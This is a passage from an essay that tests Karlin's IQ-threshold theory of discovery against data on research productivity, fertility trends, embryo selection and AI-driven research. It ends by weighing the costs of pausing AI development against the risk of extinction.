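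Mokyr and Karlin agree that a small minority makes most discoveries, but they disagree about what was scarce. In the formula reconstructed from Karlin's essay, a Chinese scholar with an IQ of 160 who spends 20 years on examinations counts as a potential discoverer of calculus. In Mokyr's account, he contributes nothing to its discovery because neither his beliefs nor his career lead him toward it.

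The dates somewhat favour Mokyr. Between 1650 and 1750 Europe's population grew by only a third, from 105 to 140 million, far too little to explain the change in pace that followed. Rising literacy could explain some of the difference. But cultural explanations have a weakness, since one can always look back at a successful society and find a belief that seems to have caused its success. Mokyr's account would be more convincing if someone showed that places where Bacon's ideas arrived early later invented more than equally literate places where they arrived late.

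### Falling research productivity

Modern data let economists count researchers directly. To see whether discovery is getting harder, they have to divide progress by research effort, because total output can rise even when each scientist produces less. In an example from the essay *Long Stagnation*, scientists become half as productive but there are 3.75 times as many of them, so total output still rises by almost 90%.

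Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of a measure of technology by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers. For the American economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had, if anything, slowed. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, halving every 13 years.

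Computer chips are the best-known case because progress was so regular. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern called Moore's law. According to Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable*, which draws on the paper, each doubling now takes 18 times as many resources as it did in the 1970s. Crop yields have also risen steadily while the research effort behind them grew fast.

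Percentages are the right measure of progress if each discovery improves a technology proportionally, even though doubling the transistors on a chip meant adding a few thousand in 1971 and means adding billions today. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, Webb argues that a new material that makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension lets a manufacturer fit 5% more on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million.

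Teresa Fort and colleagues offer a more recent challenge in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They linked American firms to their patents over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen. The relationship between patents and a firm's growth was fairly stable, but growth from other causes had weakened. On this evidence, researchers may be as inventive as ever while the economy slows for other reasons. However, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can file more of them without inventing more. The finding also doesn't affect the chip figures, which are based on transistors rather than economic growth.

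If the threshold started at an IQ of 150, it would have to rise to about 161 to explain those chip figures, since that would cut the share of people above it 18-fold. This is roughly in line with Karlin's guess for mathematics, which rises by ten points in the half-century to 2003. But a strict cut-off is hard to reconcile with how chipmakers kept up their pace, which was by hiring. If the industry had already employed most of the suitable people above the threshold, most new recruits would have fallen below it and contributed nothing. Either there was a large reserve of very able people to draw on, which is possible as chipmaking spread to Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, or people below the supposed threshold were useful.

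### Other reasons why progress might get harder

Several explanations besides Karlin's fit a fall in research productivity, and they lead to different expectations about who makes discoveries and what would help.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Rising discovery threshold | Discoverers' measured ability rises over time, and extra researchers of moderate ability add little |
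| Exhausted easy finds | Productivity is high in new fields and falls as they age, and more labour or equipment helps |
| Burden of knowledge | Researchers start later, specialise more and work in larger teams |
| Bureaucracy | Similar scientists achieve more under funders with fewer rules |
| Weaker recruits | New researchers score lower than earlier ones, while the best are as productive as ever |

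People often treat the claim that discoveries are getting harder as the same as the claim that they require more intelligence. Works in Progress gives the usual argument for the first claim, that nobody can invent fire or the wheel again, so later researchers have to work on harder problems. But some harder problems only require more resources. Testing 100,000 chemical compounds instead of 100 takes more money and more assistants, but the assistants don't have to be cleverer than before. The argument supports Karlin's theory only if the remaining problems need people of rarer ability. Freethink's *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* adds that every invention happens only once, in any period, so the fact that a past one can't happen again doesn't show that opportunities are running out.

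The burden of knowledge is the idea that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. As this idea predicts, the economist Benjamin Jones found that American inventors were getting their first patents later, specialising more and working in larger teams. Karlin's mastery threshold is similar, but with IQ in place of years of study. The two are hard to separate because cleverer people learn faster. One difference is that better textbooks would shorten the years of study, and teams can divide up the learning, whereas ten people with an IQ of 130 can't substitute for one with 170.

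Weaker recruits would produce the same statistics even if discoveries were no harder than before. Suppose a field employs the ablest 1 in 10,000 people, those above an IQ of about 156. If it grows 18-fold, it has to take people down to about 144, and output per researcher falls because the average researcher is less able. One could distinguish this from a rising threshold by tracking only the few hundred best people in a field. If their productivity holds steady, weaker recruits explain the decline. If it falls too, the work has probably become harder.

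Economists have good data on team sizes, ages and spending, but nobody has comparable ability scores for the people who made major discoveries in 1950 and in 2000. Without those scores, the slowdown is compatible with Karlin's theory but gives no reason to prefer it to other explanations.

### Can the theory be refuted?

Karlin gives calculus a discovery threshold of 150 and a date of about 1650. If Europeans had discovered it in 1500 instead, a threshold of 145 would have fit equally well. Nobody knows the average IQ of 17th-century Europe, and estimates of literacy are rough. Because all three numbers can be adjusted, some combination will fit almost any date.

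Apparent counterexamples are just as easy to explain away. The physicist Richard Feynman reportedly scored 125 on an IQ test at school, 35 points below Karlin's threshold for the mathematics of the 1950s. Admirers usually reply that the test must have been bad, and they may well be right, because such tests measure the top of the range poorly. But if people accept high scores as confirmation and dismiss low ones as the product of bad tests, no score can count against the theory.

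The theory is still testable, but researchers would have to set the thresholds without looking at the dates of the discoveries. For example, mathematicians could rank old results by difficulty, or researchers could see which students can rediscover them from the knowledge available at the time. They would also have to estimate literacy from evidence such as signatures on marriage registers, and ability from something other than achievement. The theory would then have to predict dates that its author hadn't used, and do so more accurately than a model with only population and literacy.

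Japan offers a partial test, because its mathematicians worked in near isolation from Europe's until the 19th century. One could estimate the threshold for each discovery from its date in Europe, then predict when Japan should have reached it, given its population and literacy. Around 1700 Japan had about 30 million people to Europe's 120 million. With similar literacy and ability, it would have had a quarter as many very able people and should have advanced more slowly. Yet Seki Takakazu was working with determinants, a tool for solving systems of equations, in 1683, about ten years before Leibniz described them in a letter. The Bernoulli numbers appeared in print under Seki's name in 1712, a year before Jacob Bernoulli's own account. These are famous coincidences, so a fair comparison would also include the many European results that Japanese mathematicians never reached.

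## What does the theory imply for AI and for a future without it?

If every discovery takes more ability than the last, and the world stops producing more able people, progress has to slow. Karlin puts the discovery threshold for mathematics at an IQ of 160 in the 1950s and 170 in 2003, a rise of ten points in about half a century. During the next ten-point rise, the pool of people above the threshold would be 21 to 32 times smaller than at the same stage of the previous one. With the same population and output per discoverer, getting from 170 to 180 would take more than a thousand years.

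That number is only as reliable as Karlin's guesses, but it shows what kind of stagnation the theory implies. Progress keeps getting slower but never quite stops, because the threshold rises only when somebody makes a discovery.

Population growth and better schooling could not make up for this loss. In 2024 the United Nations projected that population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, only a quarter more than today. If half of the world's people can now read well enough to learn a new subject from texts, universal schooling could at most double the pool. Together, these changes would enlarge the pool by a factor of at most 2.5, while the loss is a factor of at least 21.

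### A shrinking population

Charles Jones, who amended Kremer's model so that discoveries can get harder, reached a similar conclusion without assuming anything about intelligence. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), he asked what happens if population shrinks indefinitely, as it will if women keep having fewer than about two children each.

If the population falls by 1% a year, which is roughly what happens when women have 1.5 children each, people will do 99% as much research next year as this year, about 98% the year after, and so on. All future research then adds up to only 100 years' worth at today's level, even if the population takes thousands of years to die out. That finite amount of research produces a finite amount of new knowledge, so living standards level off as the population heads towards zero. They don't fall, because the survivors can still use every existing invention.

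In the notation of Jones's equation, if technology now grows at a rate r and population shrinks at a rate d, technology ends up at

(1 + (1−φ) × r/d)^(1/(1−φ))

times its present level. Take r and d to be 1% each and 1−φ to be 3, which is about what Bloom and his colleagues' figures for the American economy imply. The answer is 1.6, so all future progress would raise the level of technology by only 60%. If discoveries weren't getting harder at all, the factor would be 2.7, which steady growth of 1% a year delivers in a single century.

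Jones's result requires the decline to continue for centuries, and it might not. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Future Fertility* that groups such as the Hutterites and Mormons have more children than average. If their descendants continue to do so, these groups will make up a growing share of the world's population. A group of eight million that doubled every 25 years would number about eight billion after 250 years.

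This would restore technological progress under Karlin's formula only if such groups also produced researchers, but Hutterite children have traditionally left school early. If population recovered while technology stagnated, the Malthusian half of Kremer's model would eventually apply again, and incomes would fall.

### Is average ability falling?

Another worry is that cleverer people may have fewer children, which would lower average ability over the generations. Augustine Kong and colleagues looked for this in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), using genetic data from about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. They gave each person a score based on genetic variants more common among people who stay longer in education. People with higher scores had fewer children, and the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations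 a decade. Kong and his colleagues estimated the loss at around 0.04 IQ points a decade, or perhaps 0.3 if the score could capture all the relevant genes.

At the higher rate, average IQ would fall by three points in a century. Because the share of people above 160 is so sensitive to the average, there would be 58% fewer of them. At the lower rate, the average would fall by 0.4 points, and there would be about 11% fewer people above 160.

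Over roughly the same period, though, the Flynn effect raised scores in many countries about ten times as fast as the higher estimate would lower them. Schooling is probably one of the causes. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018) that each extra year of school adds one to five IQ points. Better nutrition and less lead in the air also help. If part of the rise was only familiarity with test puzzles, that part doesn't offset the genetic loss, but about a tenth of the rise would be enough to offset even the higher estimate.

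Scores have since fallen in some rich countries, including Norway. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg compared brothers in Norwegian conscription records and found that scores had also fallen within families, with younger brothers scoring lower than older ones. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which parents have the most children can't explain this difference. Something in the environment therefore caused most of Norway's decline.

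The fertility pattern also varies between countries. Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay found that among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, those with higher scores had more children. The genetic decline is probably real in some countries, but it is slow enough that modest improvements in schooling and health could outweigh it for a long time.

### The biological way out

In 2015 Karlin expected genetic enhancement to end any slowdown. The physicist Stephen Hsu had claimed that genetic engineering could produce people cleverer than anyone alive. In the passages Spahn quotes, Karlin doubts this because of animal breeding experiments, but considers gains of four to five standard deviations (60 to 75 IQ points) "entirely possible". If a tenth of a major country such as China adopted the technology, he expected an explosion in elite mindpower to begin two decades later and soon rival the Renaissance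 or the Enlightenment.

Assuming the technology is possible, the arithmetic supports an effect of this scale. Of 10 million children, slightly more than were born in China in 2024, about 317 would have an IQ above 160 without enhancement. If enhancement gave a tenth of them an average IQ of 160, with the usual spread, about 500,000 would. The number above 170 would rise from about 15 to about 250,000.

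Such gains are conceivable because intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and nobody has close to all the favourable ones. Suppose there are 10,000 variants with equal effects, and each person has an even chance of getting the favourable version of each. The average person has 5,000 favourable versions, with a standard deviation of 50. If genes were the only cause of differences in ability, someone five standard deviations above average would have only 5,250. But researchers would have to know which variants raise ability, and the effects would have to keep adding up far outside the normal range. Breeders have produced chickens about four times as heavy as 1950s breeds at the same age, but those chickens are prone to leg and heart trouble.

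Parents' current options are much more limited. A clinic can create several embryos by IVF, test their genes and implant the one with the best score. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that the top-scoring of ten embryos would be about 2.5 IQ points above their average. Companies now advertise larger gains, but even three times Karavani's estimate would be an eighth of the low end of Karlin's range.

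Creating 1,000 embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain from selecting the best one. The best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the group's mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. If a tenth of the 10 million children gained 2.5 IQ points each, the number above 160 would rise from 317 to about 350.

In April 2024, in *Putin, AI, Ukraine, Crypto, the Noosphere, Futurism, and Other Stuff* (2024), Karlin and the journalist Robert Wright discussed whether a "bio-singularity" was near. By January 2025, according to Khan, Karlin was promoting one. The researcher Beren Millidge uses the word for an explosion of progress driven by genetically enhanced humans, as an alternative to one driven by AI.

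In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), Millidge lists what a biosingularity would require. Scientists would need to make human eggs and sperm in the laboratory, which they have so far managed only in mice. They could then breed and select embryos over many rounds without waiting for anyone to grow up. They would also need artificial wombs, cheap and reliable genetic testing of embryos, far better data on what each variant does, and a way to edit many genes at once. Millidge expects this to take 15 to 30 years. The children would then need about 20 years to grow up, so the effects would arrive in 40 to 50 years at the earliest. Money might not be the obstacle, because at Millidge's rough figure of $100,000 per child, $1 trillion a year, about what companies spend on data centres, would pay for 10 million children.

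### Would enhanced humans be safer than AI?

Some people who fear AI hope that much cleverer humans could work out how to make it safe. *FAQ*, a post in favour of genetically engineering embryos, presents greater human intelligence as among the best ways to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. The post also tries to answer the objection that AI will arrive before these cleverer humans do.

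Millidge raises a different objection, that giving power to a new population of geniuses would be safe only if they cared about everyone else. AI researchers face the same problem, known as alignment, with their machines, but he thinks it would be harder with people. Developers can pause an AI model, read at least some of its reasoning, restore an earlier version, and copy one that behaves well, none of which they can do with a person. Every enhanced child would be different, and an experiment in raising them better would take 20 years. We also already know that clever people can be selfish and good at hiding it.

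Most of this is true, but it compares how well we could control the two, and control matters less if the starting point is safer. Enhanced children would have human emotions and grow up in families. They would also arrive slowly, giving society 10 to 20 years of warning, as Millidge concedes. His case is stronger for the IQs of 300 he has in mind than for the 160 to 175 that Karlin expected, since we already live with a few people in the lower range. A million more of them every year would still greatly change who holds power.

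Investors don't seem to regard the two routes as rivals. According to Mother Jones (2026), Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Sam Altman have all backed genetic-optimisation startups and invested heavily in AI.

### Machines as researchers

AI doesn't come up in the passages from Karlin's essay that Spahn quotes, but it would fit easily into the theory. A machine that can do research adds to the pool of discoverers without more people being born. It takes about 25 years to raise and train a mathematician, and most people can't become great ones. But once one copy of an AI model can make a certain kind of discovery, every copy can, and the number of copies depends only on how many computers are available to run them.

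If Karlin's thresholds were strict, AI's contribution to discovery would begin abruptly. A model just below the threshold would contribute nothing, however many copies ran, but a slightly better one would add thousands or millions of discoverers at once. Its successors might pass thresholds that no human reaches. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

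This would also remove the problem that Jones describes, because research would no longer depend on the number of people. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point about work in general in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, noting that it is odd to fear both a shortage of workers in an ageing society and machines leaving workers with nothing to do.

AI is already making discoveries at the frontier of mathematics. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of Paul Erdős's problems, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, judged the solution to be from "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs.

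We can't infer from this result what IQ a human would have needed to solve the problem, because a problem can stay open for decades when few people work on it or nobody happens to try the right idea. The IQ scale also doesn't fit the models, since IQ ranks people against one another, and a model can solve an open problem and still make mistakes that few adults would. But the solution shows that progress in mathematics no longer depends only on the supply of very able humans, as it did when Karlin wrote.

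However, mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. A proposed drug has to go through years of trials, and greater intelligence can't speed up the progress of the disease being studied.

### Experiments, money and permission

The main objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that thinking is only one part of research. If thinking takes 70% of a project's time and experiments take the rest, an AI that made the thinking instantaneous would make the project only 3.3 times as fast. Companies also have to build factories, and regulators have to approve new products. Millidge makes this point about biotechnology, where a breakthrough can take decades to reach patients, while AI companies can release a new model within days.

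A reasonable reply is that better thinking also reduces the number of experiments needed. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI could choose candidates so well that only two in three failed, the same number of trials would produce over three times as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. Machines could also run more experiments in parallel, and faster growth would pay for more laboratories. The size of these gains must vary a lot by field. Software development has few such delays, but researchers who study ageing may have to wait while their subjects grow older.

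*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labour raises economic growth at least tenfold. The usual explanation is that human workers take a generation to raise, whereas an economy that can manufacture workers can reinvest its output in making more of them. But these models assume AI can replace human labour in almost every task. If a few essential tasks still need people or take time, growth will rise by much less.

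The bottleneck objection also applies to Karlin's hopes for genetic enhancement. If experiments and regulation are the main limits on science, half a million people with IQs above 160 would have to wait for the same trials as a million copies of an AI model. Anyone who expects enhanced humans to bring about a second Enlightenment assumes that ability is the main constraint, and so has little reason to doubt that capable AI would bring one about too.

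### What would it cost to delay AI?

In an online debate about pausing AI, Karlin raised the concern that clever people now have fewer children. One participant replied that embryo selection, if it became an industry, would outweigh this trend several times over. On the figures above, that is about right, but only if nearly everyone used embryo selection. It would add 2.5 points in a generation, while the fertility trend would subtract about 0.9 on the higher Icelandic estimate.

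The length of the delay matters far more. At that higher rate, a 20-year pause would lower average ability by 0.6 points and the number of people above 160 by about 16%, and the world could then resume work on AI. A ban lasting centuries would give the rising threshold, the shrinking population and the genetic trend time to add up. The theory is therefore a good argument against giving up AI permanently but a weak one against a pause, unless the pause would be hard to end. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have delayed most other technologies as well.

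Others measure the harm of delaying AI in lives lost. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. If advanced AI would quickly end disease and ageing, a one-year delay saves as many lives as it loses only if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.7 percentage points. *Guys I might be an e/acc* contains a calculation of this sort (the title refers to effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible). A reader objected that if AI is certain to kill everyone, the calculation absurdly counts a ten-year delay as 600 million extra deaths, although the delay gives eight billion people ten more years to live. The calculation also assumes that AI would save those lives almost at once, which is doubtful because clinical trials are slow.

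A future without AI could be poor and stagnant, but that has no bearing on how likely AI is to kill everyone. The forecast of stagnation affects only how much risk is worth taking to avoid it, and that depends on how much one cares about people who haven't been born yet.

Someone who cares about future people as much as people alive today will accept very long delays to reduce the risk of extinction. A later generation could end stagnation by resuming work on AI or adopting genetic enhancement, but nobody can reverse extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, on a utilitarian view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

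But Bostrom's figure assumes that humanity survives the wait. A stagnant world would still have nuclear weapons and the means to engineer a pandemic, and it would be slow to invent defences against them. If such dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the total risk would reach 10% after about 105 years and 63% after a thousand. Waiting a century for safety research that removed nearly all of a 10% risk from AI would therefore barely reduce the total risk. If 20 years of research were enough, the wait would add only about 2% of other risk and would clearly be worth it.
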